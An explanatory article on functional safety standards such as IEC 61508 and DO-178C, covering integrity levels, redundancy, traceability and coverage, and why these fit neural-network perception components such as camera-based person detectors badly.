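# Functional safety standards and machine learning

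## What is functional safety, and how do its standards decide that a system is safe enough?

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. Such systems include airbag controllers, railway signals and the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant. Since the late 1990s, engineers have followed international standards on how to design these systems and how to show an assessor that they will work. Committees wrote the standards for electronics and software whose behaviour engineers specify before building them. Neural networks get their behaviour from data, and they fit the standards badly in places.

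The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes IEC 61508, the parent standard of the family. Its basic guide to the standard (IEC, 2004) uses the example of an electric motor that may overheat to show what counts as functional safety. A sensor in the windings that cuts the power counts, but insulation that withstands the heat does not, although it protects against the same hazard.

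### A robot arm behind a guard

For example, a robot arm might load parts in a factory cell that has a fence on three sides and a light curtain (a row of infrared beams) on the fourth. An operator walks through the light curtain to clear jams. When someone breaks a beam, a safety controller opens a contactor (a heavy-duty electrical switch), which cuts power to the motors, and brakes hold the arm.

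The moving arm is the hazard, the thing that can cause harm. The risk combines how often the arm would hurt someone with how badly. Stopping the arm when a person enters is the safety function. The fence also lowers the risk, but it lies outside functional safety because it doesn't detect or switch anything.

IEC (2022) defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, and tolerable risk as the risk people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. The limit is therefore a social judgement, and IEC 61508 does not set it. According to a note in the standard's second edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), the text fixes no required level for any safety function and prescribes no single way of determining one. The standard gives engineers a procedure that leads from a tolerable risk to a graded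 requirement for the safety function, and from that requirement to a body of engineering work.

### The safety lifecycle and the V-model

The standard arranges that work as a lifecycle, from first concept to scrapping. It starts with a hazard analysis, in which a team lists how the arm could hurt people during production, cleaning, repair and foreseeable misuse. Designers then try to remove those hazards by changing the machine itself. *Machine Safety*, a Norwegian university course text (Lundteigen, 2026), ranks this first, protective devices second, and warnings and training last. A slow, weak arm might need no light curtain, but suppose this one has to be fast.

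The next step is to write the safety requirements, which specify what the function must do and how dependably. For the guard, the requirement might be that when anything breaks the light curtain, the controller shall cut motor power and the arm shall stand still within 0.5 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.8 metres in that time, so the curtain must stand at least that far from the arm's reach. The guard's integrity level specifies how dependably it must stop the arm.

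Design is followed by verification and validation. Verification checks the output of each stage against the stage before it, for instance the code against the software design. Validation checks the finished installation against the safety requirements, for instance by pushing a test rod through the light curtain's beams and timing how long the arm takes to stop. In operation, staff inspect and repair the guard, and they return to earlier stages whenever something changes. If a heavier gripper increases the stopping time to 0.7 seconds, a person walking towards the arm covers 1.12 metres before it stops, so a curtain at 0.8 metres is too close.

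Engineers usually draw the development part of the lifecycle as a V. The left side goes from the safety requirements down through the system architecture, the software architecture and the design of each module to the code at the bottom. The right side goes back up through module tests, integration tests and system tests to validation. Each test on the right checks the work against the document at the same height on the left, so module tests check a module against its design and validation checks the whole system against the safety requirements. Links between the levels, which engineers call traceability, let an assessor start at the line of code that opens the contactor and follow it up to the half-second requirement. The assessor can also find code that no requirement accounts for and ask why it is there.

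### Safety integrity levels

A safety integrity level, or SIL, grades how dependably a safety function must work, from 1 (lowest) to 4. IEC 61508 has two scales for SILs, depending on how often the function is needed. An emergency shutdown may go unused for years, so engineers use the probability that it fails when needed. For functions needed more than once a year, such as a robot guard used every day or a speed limiter that works all the time, they use the number of dangerous failures per hour.

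*ISO 61508 Development* (2024), a University of Edinburgh lecture on the standard, lists the per-demand bands and the risk reduction each provides. Lundteigen gives the hourly bands for SIL 1 to 3, and the SIL 4 band follows the same pattern.

| Level | Probability of dangerous failure on demand | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
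| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The risk reduction factor applies to functions that act only on demand. IEC's 2022 overview gives the example of a plant where, without protection, an accident would kill someone about once in 10 years. A SIL 1 function with a risk reduction of 80 brings that down to once in 800 years, but doesn't make the accident less deadly. The two failure columns differ by a factor of 10⁴ because a year has nearly 10⁴ hours. The bottom row also shows the lowest failure figures that IEC allows anyone to claim for a single system, 10⁻⁵ per demand or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

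Which level does the robot guard need? Machine builders can use a scoring method from IEC 62061, the machinery version of IEC 61508. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) funded its development, which HSE's *A methodology for the assignment of safety integrity levels (SILs)* describes. Pilz's *IEC 62061*, a page from a German maker of safety equipment, sets out the scores, and for the guard they could run as follows:

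- Severity: the arm can kill, which scores 4.
- Exposure: the operator enters about once a shift for less than ten minutes, which scores 4.
- Probability that the arm moves dangerously while someone is inside: "possible", which scores 3.
- Chance of getting out of the way: "rarely", because the arm is fast, which scores 3.

The last three add up to 10. In the matrix that Lundteigen reproduces, severity 4 with a sum of 8 to 10 gives SIL 2, and she arrives at the same scores and the same level for the door guard of a circular saw. But if the operator needs more than ten minutes to clear a jam, exposure rises to 5 and the sum to 11, which gives SIL 3, a tenfold stricter requirement. The scores are judgements, and two competent teams could easily arrive at results one level apart.

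SIL 2 requires the guard to have fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, or less than one in 114 years of continuous running. The level applies to the whole safety function, so the curtain, controller, contactor and brake together must stay below this limit.

### Random hardware failures and systematic failures

A contactor, a type of electrically controlled switch, can weld shut. Nobody knows when a particular one will, but manufacturers can test a batch and estimate the failure rate. Engineers call this a random hardware failure, and they manage the risk by calculating its probability and adding redundant components.

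Lundteigen uses the example of a type of contactor, 10% of which will have failed dangerously after 2 million operations. If the one in the robot cell also switches between work cycles, once a minute for 16 hours a day, it operates 350,400 times a year. Her formula then gives a mean time to dangerous failure of 2,000,000 / (0.1 × 350,400), or about 57 years, which is a rate λ of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. That rate is too high for the contactor to meet SIL 2 on its own.

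So the designer wires in a second one, such that either can cut the power. If the two fail independently, and if failures stay hidden until an inspection every T hours, the pair fails at a rate of λ²T. With yearly inspections (T = 8,760) that is 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, 57 times better than one contactor. Two identical contactors in one cabinet are not independent, though. They share heat, dust and a production batch. Engineers therefore assume that some fraction β of failures hits both at once, and the formula becomes

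((1 − β)λ)²T + βλ.

With β at 5%, the result is 1.3 × 10⁻⁷. The pair is still within SIL 2, but the improvement falls from 57-fold to 15-fold, and shared failures now make up three quarters of the total. At β = 100%, the result equals λ, so adding the second contactor makes no difference.

Software is in roughly that last position. Suppose the programmers forgot that the power may fail while the operator is inside the cell. The light curtain only detects someone crossing its beams, so when the power returns it detects nobody, and the arm starts up with a person beside it. No part has worn out, but the same failure will happen every time those conditions recur, and a second controller running the same program will fail in the same way at the same moment. This is a systematic failure, which means it follows from a mistake in specification, design or manufacture.

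According to IEC's overview, designers in the 1970s worried mainly about random failures, and SILs were invented because systematic failures became more important in complex systems. The overview cites an HSE study of 34 incidents involving control systems in process plants and machinery. The primary cause was specification in 44% of them, design and implementation in 15%, installation and commissioning in 6%, changes after commissioning in 20%, and operation and maintenance in 15%. About two thirds of these systems therefore had the fault before they were switched on, and a second contactor would not have helped. The sample is small, and investigators have some latitude in choosing one primary cause for each incident.

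Engineers cannot assign a failure rate to a mistake that nobody has found, so IEC 61508 prescribes how they work. It sets out reviews, design rules, programming restrictions and types of testing, which become stricter at higher SILs. For example, it highly recommends tests that run every statement of the program at SIL 2 and tests that run every branch at SIL 3.

The IEC concedes that the probability of systematic failures cannot in general be quantified, but lets developers claim the numerical target if they have met all the requirements. In a SIL 2 guard, somebody has calculated the contactors' failure rate from wear data, but nobody has calculated one for the software. The team can claim the target for the software because it followed the SIL 2 methods, which the committee chose based on experience and judgement from industry. Felix Redmill, a safety consultant, has objected that none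 of the standards explains the SIL concept satisfactorily, and that people often misunderstand and misuse it as a result.

The argument for relying on careful development by known methods is mostly practical. To show fewer than 10⁻⁶ failures per hour by testing alone, at 95% confidence, a manufacturer would need about 3 million hours without a failure, or some 340 machines running for a year in realistic conditions. SIL 4 would require at least a hundred times as many hours. This approach works to the extent that those development methods catch the mistakes that matter.

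### The family of standards

Committees in each industry have adapted IEC 61508 to their own machines. ISO 26262 covers road vehicles, and its automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) run from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers assign a level based on the severity of an accident, the exposure to it and the driver's ability to control it. Aviation grades software by design assurance level (DAL), which runs from A to E, but with A the strictest, according to lecture slides from Brown University.

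| Field | Standard | Scale | Relation to IEC 61508 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process plant | IEC 61511 | SIL 1 to 4 | Sector version |
| Machinery | IEC 62061 | SIL 1 to 3 | Sector version |
| Machinery | ISO 13849 | Performance level a to e | Older roots, later aligned |
| Railways | EN 50129 | SIL 1 to 4 | Sector version |
| Road vehicles | ISO 26262 | ASIL A to D | Adaptation, first published in 2011 |
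| Aircraft software | DO-178C | DAL A to E | Separate origin |

The scales do not convert exactly. The two machinery standards come close because both count dangerous failures per hour, and performance level d covers the same band as SIL 2. Automotive levels are harder to convert. The hardware target for ASIL D, under 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, falls in the SIL 4 band, yet engineers usually pair ASIL D with SIL 3. In the Association for Advancing Automation's *When Automotive Safety Meets Machinery Safety*, consultants from Reynolds & Moore say there is no one-to-one match and advise a formal gap analysis before a certified part moves from one field to the other. The firm sells this kind of analysis.

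The aircraft industry has kept to its own standards, although IEC's 2004 guide lists fly-by-wire flight controls among the systems that IEC 61508 could cover. RTCA, an American aviation standards organisation, published the first DO-178 in 1982, sixteen years before the first edition of IEC 61508. In *Standards Development*, The 61508 Association, a British industry group, says it expects a third edition of IEC 61508 to replace the 2010 edition in early 2027.

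### How a neural network gets its behaviour

Suppose the factory replaces the light curtain with a camera and a neural network that reports whether a person is in the cell. Unlike the light curtain, this system can detect an operator who is already inside when the power comes back.

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. The first layer multiplies the brightness of each pixel by adjustable parameters called weights, adds up the results and applies a small non-linear step, such as turning negative values into zero. Each later layer does the same to the previous layer's output, using its own weights. The last layer produces a single score between 0 and 1, which should be high when the image contains a person. The network may have millions of weights, and because they start out random, the score is meaningless at first.

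Training changes that. People collect images of the cell and label each one "person" or "no person". A training program runs a batch of images through the network and computes the loss L, a number that grows as the scores depart from the labels. Calculus gives the slope of the loss with respect to every weight w, and the program nudges each weight downhill:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w,

where η is a small step size. Then it takes the next batch, and repeats this many thousands of times. Engineers choose the data, the layout of the layers, the loss and the step size. Nobody chooses the weights.

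Engineers hold back some labelled images to test how well the trained network works. They use one portion, the validation set, to compare versions of the network and decide when to stop training. In functional safety, however, "validation" means the final check of the finished system. Engineers use the other portion, the test set, only at the end. If the network fails to detect people in 20 of 10,000 test images that contain them, its estimated miss rate is 0.2% for images like those in the test set.

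In most safety-related designs, the engineers then freeze the model, so that its weights no longer change, and load it into the controller. Every camera frame goes through the same arithmetic, and when the score passes a threshold, say 0.5, the contactor opens. If the engineers lower the threshold to 0.2, the guard will detect more people, but it will also stop the arm for more shadows and forgotten coats.

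## Why does verification against requirements break down for neural networks?

Traceability depends on an engineer having written each line of code to meet some requirement, but nobody wrote the weights of the camera network in the robot cell. DO-178C, the software standard for aircraft, specifies this tracing in detail, and researchers have tried to apply its objectives to neural networks one by one.

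### From requirement to code in DO-178C

RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE finished DO-178C in 2011. Its method is easiest to follow on an ordinary function. Ground spoilers are panels that rise from the wing after touchdown and press the aircraft's weight onto its wheels. If they rose in flight, the aircraft could lose lift and crash. The team describes this function at four levels of detail:

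- System requirement: the spoilers rise after touchdown and never in flight.
- High-level software requirement: the software shall raise the spoilers when the crew has armed the lever and the wheels either carry weight or spin.
- Low-level requirement: which sensor readings count as "carrying weight" and "spinning", and how often the program checks them. A programmer must be able to write the code from this without further information.
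- Source code: if armed and (weight or spinning), then raise the spoilers.

The team records the links between neighbouring levels in both directions. The downward links show that every requirement has been implemented. The upward links justify each line of embedded code, which *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) describes as the purpose of recording them. A leftover command for raising the spoilers on the test bench, for example, has no link to a requirement. Engineers call such behaviour unintended function.

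The design assurance level (DAL) determines how much of this work the team has to do, and it is based on the worst effect a software failure could have on the aircraft. An objective is a result the team must demonstrate, for example that the low-level requirements trace to the high-level ones.

| DAL | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Code coverage that tests must reach |
|---|---|---|---|
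| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Statement, decision and MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Statement and decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | None, but tests must cover the high-level requirements |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | None |

DO-178C does not explain why meeting its objectives makes software safe enough. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), written by two NASA researchers for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), reconstructs the implied argument. It found that the argument relies fundamentally on the system requirements, and that the reasoning from evidence to conclusion is hard to discern. So if an objective stops making sense for a new technology, nobody can look up how much it contributed to safety.

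### Statement, decision and MC/DC coverage

Testers derive their tests from the requirements and then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code those tests have exercised. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains that the earlier edition, DO-178B, included this measure because tests based on requirements cannot reveal a function that nobody required. If every test passes and some code has still never run, either the tests are inadequate or the code should not be there.

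Statement coverage means that every statement has run at least once. Decision coverage means that every decision has come out both true and false. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) adds that each condition within a decision has changed the outcome on its own. The spoiler decision has three conditions, and four tests are enough:

| Test | Lever armed | Weight on wheels | Wheels spinning | Spoilers rise |
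|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Test 1 alone achieves statement coverage. Tests 1 and 2 achieve decision coverage, but a program that checked only the lever would pass both. Crews arm the lever during the approach, so that program would raise the spoilers before touchdown. It would fail test 3. All four tests together achieve MC/DC, because tests 1 and 2 differ only in the lever, 1 and 3 only in the weight, and 3 and 4 only in the spin, and the outcome changes each time.

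A decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, while testing every combination of conditions takes 2ⁿ. Hayhurst and colleagues report that avionics code has contained decisions with more than 36 conditions. At 100 tests per second, testing all combinations of 36 conditions would take almost 22 years, whereas the minimum of 37 tests for MC/DC would take less than a second.

### A pedestrian detector in the same chain

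Suppose an airliner has a camera in its nose and a neural network that warns the pilots about people on foot during taxiing. The network takes a 64-by-32-pixel image, or 2,048 brightness values. A layer of 64 units processes these values, and a final unit produces the score. The network has 131,136 weights, which is very few by current standards.

The system requirement might be to warn the crew of any pedestrian within 50 metres. The high-level requirement then has to define a pedestrian. A mechanic lying under a wheel and someone in a wheelchair should count, but a life-size figure on an advertisement shouldn't. It's less clear whether a person should count when only their legs are visible behind a baggage cart. Readers understand "a human being on foot", but a programmer can't compute it, and any rule about pixels will leave some people out.

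Teams can write a statistical requirement instead, such as detecting 99.5% of pedestrians. Testers can check this requirement, but it doesn't specify which people the network may miss. If wheelchair users make up 0.5% of the people on the apron, a network that misses all of them could still pass.

The next link runs from the high-level requirement to low-level requirements and code. "Multiply, add up, set negative results to zero" is a good low-level requirement for the arithmetic, but the link fails for the weights. If weight number 70,000 is 0.013, no document explains that value, and if a fault changed it to −0.2, no reviewer could tell from the requirements which number was right. *Formal and Practical Elements* (2023) states that nobody can map the parameters of the intermediate layers to requirements, so the two-way link breaks.

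Structural coverage fails in a different way, because it is too easy to achieve. The program runs the same few loops over the weights for every picture. Some of the 64 sums will almost certainly be negative and others positive, so one picture exercises both the step that sets negative sums to zero and the step that leaves the others alone. That gives full statement coverage. Every decision in the program has a single condition, so adding a second picture, with a score on the other side of the threshold, achieves MC/DC, the coverage criterion for software whose failure could destroy an aircraft. The first picture would also run every line if the network still had its random weights from before training.

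*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) makes the same point about coverage, citing an experiment in which one random input achieved 100% coverage. Researchers have since proposed measures that count neurons instead of lines of code.

With a neural network, engineers can no longer find unintended functions by tracing code back to requirements. For example, ground crew wear reflective vests, so most people in the training pictures will have a bright stripe across the chest. The trained network might respond mainly to the stripe, and would then miss a passenger who wanders onto the apron in a dark coat. In an ordinary program, this rule would be a line of code that matched no requirement, so tracing would expose it. In the network, the rule is spread over thousands of weights, and tests can reach 100%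 code coverage without revealing it.

### What the industry's gap analyses found

The Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute (AVSI), a research body at Texas A&M University, worked with Airbus, Boeing, NASA, the FAA and others to assess how far existing standards fit machine learning. AVSI's *AFE 87 Final Report* (2020) lists the DO-178C objectives that a learned component may be unable to satisfy, including those for low-level requirements, integration and verification. The main reason it gives is that the network's weights and connections can be written out but do not describe the intended behaviour. The report calls the current guidance "necessary but insufficient", meaning that a team should still apply it to the code that runs the network but needs something further for the network itself.

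AVSI also examined the problem at the level of the whole aircraft. In aviation too, analysts do not assign software a failure probability and rely on the development process to keep out dangerous design errors. Assuming that it does, a manufacturer can run the same program on several computers to guard against hardware failure. That assumption may not hold for a learned component, and identical networks would all make the same error, such as missing a pedestrian.

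The other analysis is SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), which a joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, an engineering standards body, published as AIR6988 and ER-022. It assesses whether the software, hardware and system standards are compatible with typical machine learning development, and outlines what a new standard would need. The committee later summarized its findings on one slide, in SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). Existing standards assume that engineers work from requirements and models, that people design software for other people to audit, and that source code traces to functional requirements. With machine learning, engineers start from data, people cannot directly understand the design, and the machine's low-level design does not trace directly to the function's purpose.

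*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, summarizes both reports as concluding that traditional development assurance is not sufficient on its own. Their agreement is less independent than it looks, because AVSI's members helped to set up the standards committees, and EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* (2021) took for granted that existing standards "cannot be reliably used" and set out to establish how and why. AVSI also chose not to examine specific networks. The case that traditional assurance is insufficient rests mainly on how the chain works, which anyone can check on a network as small as the pedestrian detector.

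### Can data or weights stand in for the missing requirements?

One reply is that the training data serves as the requirements. Each labelled picture specifies what the network should output, and engineers can trace the data to the high-level requirements, for instance by checking that it includes pictures of people kneeling, at night and in rain.

A requirement covers every case that falls under it, but a labelled picture specifies the output for that picture only. A team with 10,000 labelled pictures has specified 10,000 outputs, but not what the network should do with the next frame from the camera. AVSI concluded that a training set is "not an adequate substitute for a specification", because it may be incomplete and nobody can guarantee that it represents the possible inputs. The network may also get some of its own examples wrong. AVSI quotes Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, who analysed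 the car standard ISO 26262, as saying that a learned component is seldom fully correct even on its test data.

*Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposes a version of this tracing that places a model of the domain between the high-level requirements and the training set. A reviewer whose comments appear in the paper's appendix objected that this gives no confidence that the trained network will meet those requirements. The objection seems logically sound to me, because the trace ends at the training data and doesn't extend to the weights that training produces.

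Another reply is to treat the weights as parameter data. DO-178C lets developers keep values such as configuration tables in a separate file that can change how the program behaves without changing its code. The team must then verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents. An engineer can check each entry in a table of 20 flap settings against a document, but Dmitriev and colleagues consider the same task impossible for a large network and so rule this option out.

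Dmitriev and colleagues propose treating the trained network as the low-level requirements. A supplement to DO-178C already allows this for design models from which programmers can write code directly, and a trained network specifies every calculation the code must perform. They show that a team could then meet every applicable objective at Level D, because that level has no objectives for low-level requirements or structural coverage. Ordinary software has the same exemptions at Level D, but the argument applies only to low-stakes functions. The high-level requirements still apply, so the difficulty of defining terms such as "pedestrian" remains.

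Level C restores the missing objectives. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) applies them to a network that reads airport signs, treating the datasets as high-level requirements and the trained network as low-level requirements. One objective is that the low-level requirements comply with the high-level ones, and the paper meets it by testing the network. In an ordinary project, reviewers read the design against the requirements, and testers separately run the code. Here, the design review is replaced by another test on pictures. Comparing the code with the network only checks whether programmers copied the arithmetic correctly, which matters but is not the hard part of verification.

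### The Overarching Properties

The FAA has sponsored a more radical alternative, which would replace the list of objectives with three properties. AVSI gives them as follows:

- Intent: the defined intended behaviour is correct and complete with respect to the desired behaviour.
- Correctness: the implementation is correct with respect to its defined intended behaviour, under foreseeable operating conditions.
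- Innocuity: any part of the implementation that the defined intended behaviour does not require has no unacceptable safety impact.

None of these properties mentions low-level requirements or coverage, so a developer can offer other evidence. The properties also describe what the old objectives were for. For the detector, intent concerns who counts as a pedestrian, correctness concerns whether the network finds pedestrians at dusk and in snow, and innocuity concerns whether something like the reflective-stripe rule could hurt anyone.

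But those are the same three problems. AVSI concedes that arguing for the properties is no easier than meeting the objectives, though the method of justification may differ. It adds that industry has no accepted way to show how much confidence such an argument deserves. This could be worse for an assessor than the old list, because a weak argument may be harder to spot than a missing coverage report.

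Paul, Prince and colleagues, most of them at GE, develop the approach further for the FAA in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), using the example of a system that lines an aircraft up with the runway. Their work is a research exercise, not an approval. Another FAA report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), still recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes.

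### Functions that do have a full specification

Verification against requirements is much less of a problem for some networks. Slides from NASA divide the uses of machine learning into two classes. In the first, conventional methods also work but a network is cheaper or better, so engineers can derive a specification. In the second, nobody knows how to build the function conventionally, and the only specification is a large dataset.

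Collision avoidance for drones belongs to the cheaper-or-better class. The developers of ACAS Xu computed a large table that gives the best manoeuvre for each encounter, then trained small networks to reproduce it in less memory. The networks that AVSI describes have five inputs, five outputs and 300 hidden neurons. Their weights can't be traced to requirements either, and code coverage is equally uninformative. But the table provides a reference answer for every entry, so engineers can run the networks on all the entries and list each disagreement, which would reveal unintended functions. They still have to bound how the networks behave between entries, and formal proof can help with networks this small. The table itself may contain mistakes, but people can review it.

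In a conventional vision program with hand-written rules for edges and shapes, every line would trace to a low-level requirement, but "pedestrian" would still be undefined. The specification is therefore missing because of the task, and using a neural network adds the separate problem of weights that cannot be traced to requirements. The pedestrian detector has both problems, so reviewers have neither a specification to compare its outputs with nor a readable design to inspect. Researchers at NASA (2023) have accordingly advised standards committees to begin with functions that have actionable specifications.

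A runtime monitor doesn't easily avoid this problem, since it also needs a requirement to check against. According to the NASA slides, runtime assurance is ineffective for functions specified only by data. AVSI suggests monitoring the aircraft instead of the classifier, for example by checking that it keeps a safe distance from any object, whatever the object is. A radar that triggers the brakes could do that for the taxiing airliner. It would protect the passenger in the dark coat, but the network would still be unverified.

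## What kind of failure is a wrong prediction, and can a learned component carry an integrity level?

Suppose an operator in a dark coat kneels beside the robot arm to clear a jam. The camera network scores the image 0.1, meaning "no person", so the controller leaves the power on. No part has worn out, and the code's arithmetic is correct. IEC 61508 divides failures into random hardware failures and systematic failures, and specialists disagree about which kind this is. The classification affects what evidence an assessor will ask for.

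### Systematic, random or neither

The network is frozen, so it will give the same picture the same wrong score every time, which fits the definition of a systematic failure. According to *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (2021), IEC 61508 generally assumes that software faults are systematic, which would make all faults of a learned medical device systematic too, although the standard is not explicit about this. The survey compares biased datasets to ordinary software bugs. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) argues similarly for cars that, although training can go wrong in ways that programming cannot, the result is still an incorrect output for some input, which is how most conventional software fails.

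An assessor who accepts this must judge whether the developers followed strict enough methods. But *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) concludes that machine learning development cannot directly meet the requirements of functional safety standards, so the assessor must either reject the network or accept other methods with a much shorter track record.

The case for calling the miss random starts from the inputs. In 1993 two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, pointed out that a program is either correct or incorrect, but that its surroundings feed it an unpredictable sequence of inputs, so its errors also come at random. If Pr(x) is the probability of input x in operation, the failure probability p is the sum over all the inputs that the network f gets wrong:

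p = Σ Pr(x), for every x where f(x) is not the correct answer.

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, uses this sum to put a neural network into a fault tree, a diagram for combining failure probabilities that aviation practice reserves for hardware. Pai agrees that the network's errors are systematic and treats them as random only for the calculation. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) goes further and calls all machine learning models stochastic by nature. That is hard to reconcile with a frozen model, whose arithmetic gives the same result every time for the same input, so that the randomness comes only from the training and the inputs.

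Under this answer, the assessor must ask where the input probabilities come from, because p depends on the particular factory as well as the network. If the operators switch to dark coats in winter, p may rise even though the network is unchanged.

Others call the miss a functional insufficiency, a limit of performance or specification that can cause harm although nothing has broken. In automated driving, according to *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (2020), an input triggers a weakness in the network and causes an error, which in some situations makes the whole vehicle fail. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) describes the same path from weaknesses in the trained model to system failure. The assessor then has to ask which conditions trigger errors (kneeling, dark clothing, glare) and what stops an error from hurting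 someone. No list of triggers can be complete, so the assessor also needs some estimate of how often unknown ones occur.

These answers are compatible because the miss has a fixed cause but comes at an unpredictable time, without anything having broken. Calling it random is dangerous if it leads engineers to add a second copy of the network for redundancy, as they would with a contactor. Engineers can give a learned component a failure target, as Pai does. But an integrity level under IEC 61508 also requires the prescribed methods against systematic failures, so a good failure rate is not enough by itself.

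### How much testing shows a low failure rate?

If a network fails with probability p in each independent trial, it passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. A team that wants confidence 1 − a that the true rate is below p needs so many trials that a network with rate p would pass them all with probability a at most:

e^(−np) ≤ a, and therefore n ≥ −ln(a) / p.

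For 95% confidence, a is 0.05 and −ln(a) is almost exactly 3, so the team needs about 3/p trials without a failure. The same formula works for hours of operation.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour must stay below | Failure-free hours at 95% confidence | Time with 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 2 weeks |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 4 months |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3.4 years |
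| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34 years |

If the operator takes more than ten minutes to clear a jam, the robot guard needs SIL 3, and to demonstrate it the makers would have to run 1,000 identical cells for 3.4 years without a dangerous failure. One failure raises the required operating time from 3/p to about 4.7/p if the team leaves the network unchanged, but retraining the network restarts the count. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that even in conventional software a bad fix can do unlimited damage to reliability. Retraining can change every weight in the network at once.

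Butler and Finelli calculated the testing time for an aircraft system that may fail with probability 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies on test, engineers would wait 114 years on average for the first failure. The wait is shorter for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the wait drops to 1.3 years. A computer can process stored pictures much faster than a camera takes them, but testing a neural network this way still requires somebody to collect the pictures and determine the right answer for each.

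According to Littlewood and Strigini, an assessor who knows only that a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without failure. To expect a million failure-free hours after testing for a thousand, the assessor must have expected roughly a million before the test began. That belief could come from the development method's record, but if a method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects, the expected probability of another success is only (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance that the next project will not succeed is still 1 in 12. The same limit applies to the methods of IEC 61508, though they at least have been in use for decades.

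*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validation at SIL 4, though another part of the standard acknowledges how difficult it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way.

### When the network has already made errors

The zero-failure formula is no help to a team whose network has missed 20 people in 10,000 test pictures. For a measured error rate, the team can use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the measured rate m is likely to lie from the true rate r:

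P(|m − r| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

To estimate the miss rate to within ε, with a probability of at most δ of being wrong, the team needs n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) independent pictures. With 10,000 pictures and δ at 5%, ε is 1.4 percentage points. The measured miss rate is 0.2%, but the team can only conclude that the true rate is below about 1.6%. *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (2020) recommends using such a bound, rather than the measured rate, in the risk analysis.

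Hoeffding's inequality gives a needlessly high upper limit for rare errors because it doesn't take their rarity into account. An exact binomial calculation on the same 20 misses gives an upper limit of about 0.3%. The required number of pictures also grows with 1/ε², so a tolerance of 10⁻⁷ would take about 180 trillion, compared with 30 million for the zero-failure test. The inequality works better for error rates of around a few percent. Pai uses it with 26,393 pictures to check a miss rate of about 10% to within 1.2 percentage points, at δ = 0.001.

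### A camera with 30 frames a second

The camera in the robot cell takes 30 pictures a second, or 108,000 an hour. If every wrong frame were hazardous, the SIL 3 limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour would allow an error rate of 10⁻⁷ / 108,000 per frame, or about 10⁻¹². A network that misses 0.2% of people has an error rate about two billion times higher than that.

The comparison is too harsh, because a single wrong frame rarely hurts anyone. The cell is empty most of the time, and the next frame comes a thirtieth of a second later. Suppose the guard can process five frames before the arm can reach the operator, and cuts the power if it detects a person in any of them. If the errors were independent, the probability of missing the operator in all five would be 0.002⁵, or 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. But consecutive frames are almost identical, so if the network misses the dark coat in one frame, it will probably miss it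 in the next four. The probability of five misses is then close to 0.002, almost eleven orders of magnitude higher.

Correlation also makes the requirement easier in one respect. If errors last a second at a time, an hour contains 3,600 separate opportunities for an error instead of 108,000, so the allowed probability of error at each one rises to 3 × 10⁻¹¹. But the test data shrink by the same factor, so an hour of video counts as at most 3,600 trials, and far fewer if it shows the same operator in the same coat throughout.

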